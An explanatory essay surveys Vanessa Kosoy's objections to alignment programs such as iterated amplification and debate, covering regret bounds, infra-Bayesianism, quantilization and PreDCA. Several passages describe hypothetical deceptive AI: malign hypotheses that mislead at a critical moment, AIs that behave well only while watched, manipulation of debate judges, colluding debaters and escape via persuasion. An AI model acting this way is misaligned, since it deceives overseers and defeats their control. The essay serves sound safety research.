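# Vanessa Kosoy's objections to other AI alignment programs

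## What does Vanessa Kosoy ask of an alignment proposal?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their users want, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician who works on the learning-theoretic agenda, an approach that seeks mathematical guarantees that a learning agent will serve its user's values. In 2025, the forum profile *Vanessa Kosoy* listed Kosoy as research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at ALTER, and a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. Kosoy has also commented for years on other people's programs, mostly on the linked discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in replies, reviews of older posts, and a "shortform", a running thread of brief notes.

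Those programs differ a good deal. In Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, a person works with many copies of an AI, developers train a new AI to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe. Shard theory is the view that values are many context-dependent influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement. John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is that many different minds converge on the same high-level concepts.

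### A guarantee and its assumptions

Kosoy's underlying demand is that the AI rest on an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis "as a mathematical fact", a phrase from her December 2022 shortform reply to the researcher Martín Soto. Neither a record of good behavior so far nor a plausible story about what training tends to produce would meet that demand.

Kosoy wants alignment theory to work like cryptography, where researchers prove a protocol secure by assuming that certain problems are hard to compute. Nobody has proved those assumptions, but they are precise and people have attacked them for decades. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy asks for a model in which one can prove that a design is aligned, or at least state a rigorous and well-supported conjecture that it is. Kosoy accepts that such a proof would not give certainty. Engineers would still have to check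 that its assumptions hold in the actual machine, just as a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. But a proof would leave fewer things to doubt and state them all explicitly, while an informal argument may hide an assumption at any step.

Kosoy thinks an alignment proposal cannot rest on experiments alone, because without a theory nobody knows how far a result carries over to a larger system or a different design. This objection applies most strongly to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (December 2023), Kosoy observes that researchers do not know which conditions on the data and the training objective make a network generalize well. Informal safety arguments often rely on an idealized learner that weighs all simple programs. Deep learning does not work this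 way, since the simple versions of that learner are computationally intractable. A protocol that looks safe on paper could therefore misgeneralize in practice, and Kosoy sees no way at present to tell whether it would.

### Regret bounds

The guarantee Kosoy usually has in mind is a regret bound. Regret is the gap between what a learner earns and what it would have earned had it known the relevant facts from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays a coin on 60 percent of pulls and another on 40 percent. A player who knew which was better would expect 600 coins from 1,000 pulls. A learner that spends 50 pulls on the worse machine before settling on the better one expects 590, so its regret is 10. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret. If that limit grows like the square root of the number of pulls, the average loss per pull shrinks toward zero, whichever machine is better.

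A performance guarantee becomes a safety guarantee when the score measures what the user cares about, though getting that score to the learner is a large part of the problem. The other difficulty is that many desirable bounds are false. In the first of Kosoy's two examples in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the agent makes a single irreversible choice between actions A and B. In one world, A gives a reward of −1 forever and B gives +1 forever; in the other, the rewards are reversed. No learner can do well in both worlds, because it can only find out which one it is in by choosing. Kosoy calls such irreversible mistakes traps, and most known bounds for agents that act over time assume there are none.

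The second example shows that even without traps, a bound on the order of K^α · τ^β · T^δ is impossible, where K measures how much information describes the environment, τ is how long it takes to get from one state to another, T is the length of the run, and δ is less than 1. Suppose the environment is a terminal that gives reward only after the agent types a secret string of n+1 bits. Its description is short, with K about n, and τ is n+1, but finding the string takes on the order of 2^n steps. For n = 40, that is over a trillion steps, while K and τ are both around 40. As n increases, 2^n outgrows any fixed power of n, so a guarantee would need a bound of a different form.

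Kosoy's work on traps shows how a proposal can meet the standard. Steven Byrnes explains it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021). In delegative reinforcement learning, the AI and a human share one set of actions, such as the keys of a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the human act. If the human never falls into a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action, Kosoy can prove a regret bound even when traps are present. The assumption about the human is strong, but it is stated explicitly, so one can ask whether it is true.

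A later scheme weakens this assumption by letting the human make mistakes, but the human must still be well calibrated about the risk of failure. Suppose the human, acting alone, has at most a 1 percent chance of causing disaster in the next hour. The AI draws five courses of action from its model of what the human might do and takes the one it judges most promising. However badly the AI judges them, the chance of disaster is at most about 5 percent, and the AI takes over only when the expected gain outweighs the added risk. Choosing among the better draws from a trusted source, instead of searching for the best possible action, is called quantilization. Weakening assumptions in this way follows the research method Kosoy described in the comments under Byrnes's post, which is to start with as many simplifying assumptions as needed, provided some of the core difficulty survives, solve that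 case, and then relax them.

### When no hypothesis is true

Many learning guarantees need the problem to be realizable, which means that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Suppose a learner at two slot machines considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, the left machine pays a coin 60 percent of the time and the right 50. Under the second, the left pays 10 percent of the time and the right 70. If either is true, a few pulls on the left are enough to tell which. Now suppose the left actually pays 60 percent of the time and the right 70, so neither hypothesis is true. A learner that starts on the left sees it pay 60 percent of the time, becomes nearly certain of the first hypothesis and never switches. It loses a tenth of a coin per pull on average, or 1,000 coins over 10,000 pulls, and can't detect the mistake because everything it sees on the left machine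 fits the first hypothesis.

This is the normal case for an AI in the real world. Its hypotheses have to be simple enough for it to compute with, and the world is more complex than that. The world also contains the AI itself and other agents of similar power. If two such agents, Alice and Bob, model each other in full, Alice's model of Bob has to include Bob's model of Alice, which has to include Alice's model of Bob, and so on without end.

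Malign hypotheses are a separate danger because they can do harm even when a correct hypothesis is available. A malign hypothesis predicts well until a wrong prediction would serve some other agent's goals. For example, a program that forecasts river levels for the operators of a dam might include two hypotheses. One is an ordinary model of rainfall. The other amounts to an agent that models the river just as well but intends to give one false forecast, on the day when doing so will flood the valley. The two agree for 1,000 days. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, reweights hypotheses by how well they predicted, so the ratio of their weights stays where the starting assumptions put it. If those assumptions favored the malign hypothesis, it controls the forecast on day 1,001. A regret bound that only counts errors would record one mistake in 1,001 days, which is an excellent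 score even though that mistake flooded the valley.

Christiano argued that this is a real problem for the universal prior, an idealized starting point that favors simpler hypotheses. In the *Critical review*, Kosoy agrees and attributes the problem to learners whose starting assumptions privilege their own point of view.

### Infra-Bayesianism and its physicalist extension

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, addresses the first of these problems. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave open whatever the learner has no grounds to predict. One such hypothesis is "The left machine pays at least 60 percent of the time, and the right one could do anything." A hypothesis like this can be exactly true even if the world is far too complicated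 to describe in full. The agent picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best, as if an opponent, which Kosoy calls Murphy, chose the unknown details. Theorists can still prove regret bounds, measured against what the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy's master's thesis did so for a family of slot-machine problems, and Kosoy later posted a paper, with Appel as first author, on bounds for a broader class of decisions. Byrnes raised the possibility that the theory requires too much computation to use in practice and mainly helps with clear thinking and proofs.

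Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the privileged point of view. The classic model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, prefers hypotheses that give a short description of the agent's own inputs. Scientists instead look for short equations about particles or fields, and the equations for the colors falling on one person's retina would be very long. A physicalist hypothesis therefore describes the universe from outside, including which computations it runs, and the agent's goals refer to those computations rather than to its own inputs. Kosoy writes that such agents "arguably" escape the problem of malign hypotheses because they lack the bias that produces it, which is a much weaker claim than the standard requires.

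### Four ways to run the field

Within a week of the review of Christiano, Kosoy published *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, which discusses how the field should go about finding an alignment proposal. It describes four paths. The conservative path, Kosoy's favorite, is to halt other work on AI capabilities as far as possible and develop the mathematics of agents until researchers can propose a design with high confidence. They then run tests chosen to do little harm if the theory is wrong, and make them more ambitious until people can deploy an AI system that defends against unaligned ones. The incrementalist path is to find an advance in capability by any means, work out how to align the new system, check the result, and repeat. Kosoy takes this to be the plan that the more safety-conscious people at leading AI companies present as theirs.

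The "butlerian" path is to postpone transformative AI indefinitely. Kosoy thinks that defending a world without such AI against anyone who builds it would probably be harder than solving alignment, and that success would mean giving up enormous value. On the "transhumanist" path, which Kosoy attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, people halt AI, use technology to raise human intelligence, and leave alignment to the augmented humans. Kosoy doubts that this is quicker or reliably safe, since changing a brain nobody understands could alter a person's values without anyone noticing. Kosoy would still accept it as a parallel effort because it does not speed up AI.

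Kosoy argues for theory largely by arguing against incrementalism. Capability advances leak, and careless developers build on them before anyone has aligned the previous round of systems. Theoretical results can leak too, but turning them into a dangerous system usually takes more work, so the theoretical path does less harm if regulation fails. Progress may also come in jumps that make earlier alignment techniques useless. The objection closest to Kosoy's own standard is about how developers check for alignment. Kosoy wrote that companies in effect call a system aligned when it behaves well enough to sell, and an AI that cooperates only while humans hold power over it would pass that test. Catching such an AI would take tools that detect unintended motives inside the system, but it is unclear how anyone would know that the tools work without a theory or some other trusted measurement.

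Kosoy argues that "a competent civilization" would prefer the conservative path, but concedes that this does not show it is the best bet for ours. One commenter under *AI Alignment Metastrategy* complained that the conservative path got less scrutiny than the others. Another argued that Kosoy had conflated going slowly with relying on mathematics, and that the case for relying on mathematics was "just loose intuitions and preferences". The distinction is fair, because someone could accept the arguments about leaks and jumps as reasons for caution about capabilities, then spend the time gained on neuroscience or on experiments with existing models. Only the argument about measurement favors theory, and even there Kosoy allows for an alternative.

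### The wrong machines, or too late

Kosoy's review had placed Yudkowsky near the theorists' camp, but he rejected that description. "I don't think paper solutions will work either", he replied, and said humanity should back off and augment itself first.

Byrnes made the more detailed case. He worried that the theory covers learners that adjust the weights on a list of hypotheses, and that such learners will stall far below human level. He argued that to invent new concepts, a system has to steer its own thinking toward what looks promising, as a person does when working on a problem. A system that does this has goals, he argued, and they may not be the ones its designers intended. A regret bound for such a system would have to deal with those goals explicitly. Byrnes could not point to a flaw in the argument that an AI would leave its off-switch alone merely because seizing it would score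 badly and so violate the bound, but the argument seemed to him too easy.

Kosoy replied in the comments that the theory is not confined to one kind of machine. In Kosoy's view, any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, must have regret that vanishes in the limit relative to some natural prior, though theorists cannot yet describe the prior or how fast the regret vanishes. This answers the objection that nobody builds Bayesian agents, because a regret bound constrains what a system does, however it works inside. It does not answer Byrnes's other point. A bound is of little help until someone proves it for the system in question, and the proof may have to deal with every problem he listed.

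The objection Kosoy grants most readily is that the work may come too late. Kosoy says the conservative path would fail mainly because someone else builds unaligned AI first, and in 2023 most of the theoretical work still lay ahead. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reported more open problems ready for work than competent people to take them on. Kosoy would also relax the standard if time ran short. Writing on behalf of CORAL, Kosoy has said that the group hopes to build a superintelligence on its own protocol once the theory is far more developed, its assumptions have survived both theoretical study and tests on scaled-down models, and rival projects' refusal to pause has made it infeasible to wait for anything stronger.

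In July 2024 Kosoy argued in the shortform that AI proof assistants could speed up this kind of theory. By late 2026 AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics and in theoretical computer science, which is closer to Kosoy's field, and proof-checking software had verified some of the proofs.

AI provers can work through a backlog of precise conjectures, which few other alignment programs have. Deciding what to conjecture is a separate problem. In 2023, Kosoy proposed a conjecture about how far an agent's behavior determines its goals. A reader asked whether one could change the goals in situations the agent never reaches, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". Changing the value of whatever follows an action the agent never takes leaves its behavior the same. An AI prover would probably have found that counterexample in minutes. Kosoy listed several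 possible repairs, and choosing among them depends on what one thinks it means for an agent to have a goal.

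## Would iterated amplification give a capable AI that stays safe?

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification builds a strong AI out of many calls to a weaker one. Suppose a town must choose between two sites for a hospital, and the person deciding has an AI assistant that can do about an hour of human work. The person asks one copy of the assistant what each building would cost, another how often each site floods, and a third how long ambulances would take to reach each site. The third copy can split its own question by district. The person then weighs the answers and picks a site. This step is called amplification. The team can do more than any one copy, but it is slow and expensive to run. In the next step, distillation, developers train a new AI to give the team's answers directly. That AI becomes the assistant for the next round.

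*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), which includes Christiano's own comments, describes amplification as raising an ability of X to X + a, and distillation as lowering it to X + a − d. A round is worth running only if a is greater than d. If the team can do ten hours' work and the new AI can do eight, the next round starts from eight hours instead of one. If the new AI can do only one hour's work, the round gains nothing.

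Christiano wants the resulting AI to be competitive, meaning about as capable for its cost as any unsafe AI that people could build instead. If it isn't, many people will build the unsafe one, and the scheme will fail as a safety plan. He also wants the AI to be corrigible, which roughly means that it leaves people in power and lets them correct it. He promises that it will not cause a catastrophe on purpose, but not that it will avoid catastrophic mistakes.

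### Can a learner imitate the team?

In September 2020 Kosoy described an "imitation plateau", a period in which AI that imitates people gets close to human level and then improves little. Such an AI could imitate a person well but lack some of the abilities needed to learn about the world by itself, because one mind is far simpler to model than the whole world. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, replied that amplification should soon take such an AI past human level.

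Kosoy answered that distillation might fail. A team is more complex than a person, so a learner that can barely model one person may be unable to model the team. Developers could give the learner more computing power, but Kosoy thought that would be no better than speeding up the first AI. If modeling a team of ten takes ten times the computing power, developers could use that power to run the first AI ten times as fast.

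Nesov then blamed the training data, because people write down their conclusions but leave out most of the slow thinking behind them, so a learner has to guess at it. He expected that a learner could pick up the missing abilities from data that included that thinking. Kosoy saw no strong reason to think this would lead to superintelligence, since a different algorithm might think far better than any accelerated version of a human train of thought. She conceded, however, that the plateau could be short.

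The *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* develops this objection. A model trained purely to imitate has to predict everything in its source text, with no signal about which features matter. If the answer to a question is yes or no, and people word each answer in 128 equally likely ways, the answer carries one bit of information and the wording carries seven. The usual training objective weights every bit equally, so the model has to learn a great deal about phrasing and spelling that doesn't help someone who wants the answer. Where people tend to get the answer wrong, training even rewards the model for repeating their error. Kosoy concludes that a well-designed agent aimed directly at the task would need far fewer resources.

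Developers can start with an imitator and improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. Kosoy noted in 2023 that this was already standard practice, but argued that it gives up the safety that imitation was meant to provide. The system no longer simulates a person, and developers again have to worry about whether they rewarded the right thing and whether the system learned to pursue it.

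The objection applies to some versions of Christiano's scheme more than others. In his comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, he says that his preferred way to distill is to train the AI to maximize the approval of its overseer, a person working with AI assistants. An AI trained this way does not have to copy anyone's spelling, but it has a reason to look good to the overseer, so the scheme's safety depends on whether the overseer can detect its tricks.

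The leading AI models of 2026 have proved open conjectures in mathematics, but this does not show whether imitation alone would reach a plateau, because their developers also trained them with reinforcement learning. Their success is evidence that AI which starts from human text need not stay near human level, which Kosoy never denied. She said that using reinforcement learning to get past any plateau would sacrifice the safety of imitation.

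### Keeping up with a faster design

The AI also has to stay competitive. Christiano expects AI to improve smoothly, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the article Kosoy was reviewing, he denies that the ability to improve itself is a crucial threshold. He thinks that by the time AI contributes much to AI research, it will be no better at that work than people are, so progress will speed up only gradually. Kosoy thinks strong self-improvement might come early compared with other abilities and then become the main source of progress.

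Kosoy makes the point by combining two of Christiano's own models. The first is growth that follows the equation dx/dt = x², whose solution is a hyperbola, a curve that rises smoothly and reaches infinity at a finite date. The second treats a change of technology as a switch from one smooth curve to another at the point where they cross. For example, AI progress might follow two similar hyperbolas, 40/(40 − t) under present methods and 4/(22 − t) for a design built for self-improvement, where t is in years. The new design starts far behind, at 0.18 against 1, but in year 20 both reach 2. Ability doesn't jump when progress switches to the new curve, but the rate of progress rises from 0.1 per year to 1 per year, and the time left until the curve reaches infinity falls from 20 years to 2.

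If progress goes like this, a team keeping its amplified AI level with ordinary deep learning could fall hopelessly behind within months. The numbers are only an illustration, and Kosoy gave little evidence that the second curve exists. In the review, she mentions theoretical models of self-improvement without presenting them, and several key properties that human learning has and AI lacked in 2023, which she deliberately does not name. One commenter placed the jump at a different point, expecting steady progress until AI can do research autonomously, and only then a possible leap to superintelligence within months.

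### Can people check reasoning in small pieces?

Splitting a question up is also supposed to protect the overseer. A deceptive AI has more ways to mislead someone in a long report than in a two-line answer. If each person sees only a small piece of the work and checks it separately, an AI has little opportunity to manipulate any of them. Researchers call this approach factored cognition.

Kosoy has two doubts about it. First, the AI might still have enough room to attack the overseer, or it could instead attack a weakness in the computer it runs on. Second, the work may not split up at all, at least when the task is as hard as building a defense against unaligned AI. Factored cognition is modeled on formal proofs, in which someone can check each line without understanding the whole. Kosoy argues that general reasoning works differently. People run experiments, build models to explain the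 results, and use the models to decide what to do or think about next. A complicated informal argument may require its reader to learn what amounts to a new language, which nobody can learn from a small piece of the argument.

The hospital question is easy to split because everybody already knows what cost, flooding and travel time are. But a new theory in economics might redefine "cost" in its first chapter and draw its conclusion in the tenth, and a person who sees only a paragraph from the tenth cannot judge it. A defender of factored cognition could give that person a summary of the definition, but somebody would have to check that the summary is faithful, which may be as hard as checking the theory. Kosoy gives no argument that such checks must fail. In the review, she calls factored cognition doubtful and accepts Christiano's general point that it is easier to verify a solution than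 to find one. Recent computer-checked proofs by AI systems add little evidence, since they come from the one field where Kosoy agrees that line-by-line checking works.

Christiano also expects people to learn from failures along the way. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he separates two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates: that people must get alignment right on the first try that really matters, and that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Apart from the general doubt about experiments without a theory, Kosoy replies that an AI could do well in almost every test and then act differently at one critical moment, for instance by persuading someone to let a dangerous AI out of confinement. Training would correct this behavior only when it was too late.

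### The attack from counterfactuals

In March 2021 Kosoy compared the safety of several ways to amplify an AI that predicts what people would write. The most powerful and least safe is to predict what someone would write after thinking about a problem for years, which Kosoy called amplifying by objective time. To predict the person, the AI has to predict the world around them, and a hostile AI might take over that world during those years. If it did, an accurate prediction would contain whatever text the hostile AI put in place of the person's writing, and people in the present would read that text and act on it.

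Amplifying by subjective time reduces the danger. The AI predicts a person's work over only a short period, say one day, and then predicts the same day again with the person's earlier notes on the desk. After 1,000 cycles the notes contain nearly three years of work, though the AI never predicts more than a day ahead. The drawback is that the person has to spend part of every cycle reading. Kosoy also compared amplifying by probability and by running copies in parallel, and later retracted a claim about parallel copies.

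Even short periods allow what Kosoy called the attack from counterfactuals, in which an attacker does damage from a predicted day that never happens. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance in each cycle that the predicted day includes a hostile takeover. If the cycles are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 is corrupted is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. (Kosoy's note gives 37 percent as the chance of failure, but that is the chance that every cycle is clean.) One corrupted cycle may be enough to cause failure, since every later cycle starts from its notes.

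If the risks are perfectly correlated, the total stays at 0.1 percent, because either every cycle contains the takeover or none does. Repeating the day adds little risk if the 0.1 percent reflects doubt about a fixed fact, such as whether somebody already has a dangerous AI running, but the risk accumulates if it reflects events that could go either way during the day. A scheme that relies on repeated prediction would need either an argument that most of the risk comes from doubt about fixed facts or some way to recognize and discard a corrupted cycle.

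### An AI that means well

Kosoy's deepest disagreement with Christiano is about what alignment researchers should aim for. In 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is aligned in this sense if the assistant believes the employer likes apples. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described this as dividing the problem into first giving the AI good motives and then making it competent. Both men considered the motives the urgent part. Shah argued that a well-meaning AI would make mistakes but be much less likely to cause something like human extinction.

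In a review of Christiano's essay, Kosoy argued that a well-meaning AI could mistakenly carry out sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for its user. In Kosoy's example, an AI called Alpha is trying to help its user. A malicious superintelligence called Beta gives Alpha reason to believe that Alpha is living in a simulation run by Beta, where the user would want some drastic and irreversible action. Alpha then takes that action in the real world, with terrible results. This is a version of the malign hypothesis problem in which Beta attacks by manipulating Alpha's beliefs.

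Shah accepted that this was possible in theory but thought it would be surprising, especially in an AI trained to be corrigible. He said that if Alpha could predict that the user would say no, going ahead would not be corrigible, and it would be hard to call Alpha well-intentioned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might predict that the user would say yes, because the user in the simulated world would, and that if Alpha has to be corrigible as well as well-intentioned, good intentions are not enough.

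Kosoy's alternative is a regret bound measured by the user's own beliefs about the world. Shah asked why Beta could not defeat this bound too. Kosoy proposed restricting Alpha's starting assumptions so that they always treat certain actions as safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking the user carefully limited questions. This would exclude from the start any hypothesis that required Alpha to act without asking. Shah objected that the safety came entirely from these assumptions, and that a well-intentioned AI with the same assumptions would also be safe. Kosoy agreed that such an AI would be safe, but answered that the purpose of the proof is to establish which assumptions are sufficient.

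That reply is convincing, but it does not refute Christiano, who had already written that an aligned AI could make serious errors and might even build an unaligned AI by accident. The remaining disagreement is about which work is more urgent. Shah saw no argument that a Beta scenario was likely, let alone more likely than an AI with the wrong goals. Kosoy did not supply one, but argued that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the stakes are high enough and a solution would take a long time.

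Shah used a coin example to argue for the easier target. The task is to say whether 21 coin flips gave more heads or more tails. Machine A is easy to build but misreports each flip 1 percent of the time. Machine B is perfect but has only an even chance of being finished in time. Relying on A gives the right answer about 97 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for B, counting lucky guesses when B isn't ready. Shah meant only to show that an imperfect method can be the better choice. Whether that holds for alignment depends on how much risk good motives would remove and how likely Kosoy's mathematics is to be ready in time, two things neither of them could estimate well.

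Kosoy also doubted that anyone could say precisely what good motives are. Kosoy asked whether an AI is still trying to do what a person wants if it infers the person's goals from behavior but gets them completely wrong because it started from bad assumptions about how people behave. Shah thought not, but admitted that the case was fuzzy. Kosoy then listed 14 features of Kosoy's own alignment scheme, including ways to handle inconsistent answers and changing preferences, and could not tell which of them good motives would require. Shah replied that some were only ways of implementing a feature, and that an AI with the right motives would have most of the others anyway. Kosoy did not understand the answer, and they left the matter there.

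Wei Dai, another participant, raised a case much closer to iterated amplification. An AI that imitates a well-meaning person carelessly asks a far more powerful system a question that leads that system to pursue something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitated person never wanted the harm. When Dai asked about the system as a whole, Shah said that it did not really have a single motive. But Christiano was willing to apply his definition to a system with many agents, and said that the combination is not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. An amplified AI is such a combination, so even someone who accepts Christiano's definition has to look at how the parts interact, and cannot conclude that the whole system is safe because the person in charge has good intentions.

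### Which mistakes can the AI help to fix?

Much of the scheme's promised safety comes from corrigibility. According to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, the hope is that an AI does not need detailed knowledge of human values to see that people would object to being killed, lied to or ignored. A roughly corrigible AI would also tend to become more corrigible as developers scale it up, so the first version would not have to be perfect.

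In November 2021 Kosoy argued that corrigibility is ill-defined until someone says which parts of the design might be flawed. If the AI's goal may be wrong but the part that accepts corrections certainly works, the requirement is clear, and the designers can try to prove that the AI will let them change the goal. But the part that accepts corrections may be wrong too. For example, it might misidentify who is entitled to correct the AI. No design can be guaranteed to survive every possible error in itself, so the designers have to say which errors it should survive.

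The same question applies to the hope that a roughly corrigible AI will improve. It can help people repair its remaining faults only if those faults don't affect whatever makes it want to help. Christiano could reply that this is a small thing to get right and that developers can test for it, but he would still need to define it. Kosoy is pessimistic about formalizing corrigibility mathematically, and in the *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers ambitious value learning, in which the AI infers what its users want and pursues that. Such an AI might not leave people in charge, so they might be unable to correct a mistake it made about their values.

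## Can debate or eliciting latent knowledge get the truth out of an AI?

In debate, the overseer gets help from a second AI that has a reason to expose the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, a human judge picks the more convincing one, and training rewards the winner. Suppose a city asks whether a bridge design is safe. One AI says it is, and the other points to a bolt rated for half the load it will carry. The judge could not have analyzed the bridge but can look up the bolt's rating. If every false answer has a flaw that the opponent can find and the judge can check, the best way to win is to defend the true answer.

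Kosoy has used debate in two of her own proposals, but she has also argued that it cannot work with AIs built on her physicalist theory.

### Debate as a check on explanations

In October 2019 Kosoy described Dialogic Reinforcement Learning as the alignment scheme she found most promising. It is meant to achieve a regret bound measured by the user's own beliefs, so the AI has to find out what the user believes and values. It asks questions in a formal language that can describe the world, the user's goals, and anything that might manipulate the user. Few people could read these questions, so the AI also explains each one in ordinary language. The user first decides whether the explanation is accurate and then answers.

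If the AI explained its question misleadingly, the user would answer without understanding what was asked. For example, an AI that manages a forest might ask how much the user values a quantity defined by a page of formulas, and explain it as "the number of healthy trees". Kosoy proposes that the AI also write a text attacking its own explanation, which might point out that the formulas count dead trees that are still standing. Debate has a narrow role here, since the user only has to judge whether the explanation accurately translates the question.

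Under this scheme, the user may refuse to answer, change an answer or contradict an earlier one. The AI gives more weight to later answers, points out contradictions, and asks for a firm commitment only when it is about to do something irreversible. As a safeguard, Kosoy later added that the AI would reserve a small probability for the hypothesis that all its assumptions are wrong and that it should shut down. It would shut down once it expected the user to confirm that hypothesis. She noted that the safeguard is useless if the user realizes the problem only after a catastrophe.

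One reader noted that the design had many parts and hoped for a proof that it was the answer to some simpler question. Kosoy was not sure that alignment could be reduced to simple and natural assumptions. By her own standard, the number of parts is a drawback, because each one brings an assumption that somebody has to check.

### How much manipulation can quantilization prevent?

A clever enough question from the AI could manipulate the person who reads it. Kosoy limits this risk with quantilization, in which the AI picks at random from the best fraction of the questions a trusted source might produce.

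If the trusted source causes corruption with probability ε, and the AI samples from the best fraction φ, the risk of corruption is at most ε/φ. For example, if ten out of a million questions from the source would manipulate the user, ε is 0.00001. Suppose the AI picks at random from the top 1 percent, or 10,000 questions. In the worst case, all ten harmful questions are in that group, and the chance of asking one is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. If the AI instead picked from the top ten questions, all ten might be harmful, so the bound would be 100 percent.

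The same reasoning applies when harms vary in size. On average, the AI's choices do at most 1/φ times as much harm as the source's outputs. The risk can still build up over many questions, as with repeated prediction, though Kosoy expected the AI to learn which questions to avoid.

When a reader objected that the AI could then only do what its source might do, Kosoy agreed and called this "the price of safety". The bound also depends on ε, which nobody has measured for text that could manipulate a person. Kosoy instead assumed that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a malicious one, so that some value of φ is both safe and useful.

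### Letting debates decide how far to go

Kosoy's later proposal, autocalibrated quantilized debate (AQD), is built around debate and is meant to fix what she considered arguably the biggest flaw in plain debate. A superintelligent debater might find words that stop the judge from reasoning at all, which would make the opponent's counterarguments useless. She called such utterances "Lovecraftian". Quantilization makes them unlikely if they are rare in the trusted source.

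φ is hard to choose. If it is too large, the debaters are too weak to produce a plan that would protect the world from unaligned AI. If it is too small, they may attack the judge. Kosoy proposes starting with a value that is certainly safe and using debates to decide how far to lower it. For example, the AIs might first choose from the best half of possible utterances and debate whether to move to the best tenth. If the judge says yes, they choose from the best tenth while debating whether to move to the best hundredth, and so on until the judge says no. The AIs then use the final setting to debate the plan itself.

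This works only if a debate at the last safe setting can show that the next one is unsafe. One step too far, and the judge would hear the case for stopping from debaters who can already manipulate people. Kosoy thought the debater arguing for a halt could win by presenting a plan for dealing with AI risk that was better than continuing. She also argued that the safe range probably exists, because people are far from being able to write a Lovecraftian utterance. If solving alignment is harder than writing one, she wrote, the situation is hopeless anyway.

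A commenter objected that tuning one number did not address the main difficulties, such as defining what the AI should optimize and which source to trust. Kosoy replied that the target was perfectly well defined, since it was the judge's ruling, and that she had concrete suggestions for the source. A well-defined ruling can still favor a bad answer, so Kosoy assumed that a bad answer able to survive an opponent's criticism is harder to find than a good one.

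Her suggested sources have problems too. One is a model that imitates human debaters, but she doubts whether imitation can stay competitive. Another favors text that short, fast programs could produce, but somebody would have to set its parameters, which she called a weakness.

Running the whole series of debates could take too long, so Kosoy proposed an AI that predicts the rulings. A yes-or-no ruling is much easier to predict than everything a person might write, so her main objection to amplified imitation does not apply. The predictor would still need protection from malign hypotheses. Kosoy listed a physicalist starting point among the protections, but later withdrew it, writing "Actually, this doesn't work".

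### Can physicalist agents oppose each other?

In June 2022 Kosoy gave a more general argument against combining debate with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which an agent's goals refer to the computations that the universe runs. At that time the theory allowed only monotonic goals, meaning that running more computations could never raise an agent's loss, the score it tries to keep low.

Debate is supposed to be zero-sum, so one debater's loss is the negative of the other's. Neither debater's loss can be higher in a universe that runs some computations than in one that runs none. Because the losses are negatives of each other, neither can be lower either. Each debater's loss is therefore the same whichever computations run, so neither has an incentive to win.

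Developers could give up on a zero-sum game and award one point for a win and nothing for a loss or for no debate. This satisfies the rule, but it lets the debaters gain by cooperating. Both would prefer ten rulings, five in favor of each, to a single ruling. They would want to arrange more debates and share the wins, even though an honest judge would want them to expose each other.

Kosoy saw a similar problem with imitation. An imitator should score worse for writing something the person would never write than for writing nothing, but the monotonic rule cannot penalize it for running the computation that produces the bad text. Kosoy concluded that physicalism favors value learning, because a value learner needs neither an opponent nor a penalty for failing to copy someone.

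The rule is also awkward for value learning, because people want some things not to happen. If a painful experience is a computation, the rule forbids preferring that it had never occurred. An AI restricted to monotonic goals could give the experience zero value but not negative value.

In June 2024 Kosoy revised the theory and dropped the monotonicity principle. The revised version places weaker requirements on hypotheses. If one program's output determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs must all run or all not run. Some computations may now be bad according to an agent's goals, so one debater's loss can be the negative of the other's.

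The revision therefore removes the premise of the 2022 argument. It does not show that debaters would refuse to cooperate. Kosoy had a different reason to worry about cooperation in AQD, because quantilization makes a debate slightly less than zero-sum. She suggested either designing the debaters not to cooperate or having one AI compute the best strategy for both sides. Her case for value learning can no longer rely on the argument from monotonic goals, but the drawbacks of imitation do not depend on that argument.

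### Finding the people whose values count

PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) is Kosoy's physicalist protocol for value learning. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Under each hypothesis about the universe, the AI looks for its precursors, works out which of them are human, and pursues a combination of those humans' goals.

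To infer an agent's goals, the AI looks for a goal that is simple to describe and that the agent achieves unusually well. If only one in a million randomly chosen ways of behaving would get a creature as much food as it actually gets, finding food is a good candidate for its goal.

The search for precursors also defends against malign hypotheses. Suppose the AI considers the hypothesis that an alien mind built it inside a simulation. The alien would then be a precursor that is clearly not human, so the AI would discard the hypothesis. An AI that only predicted its inputs would have no such reason to reject it.

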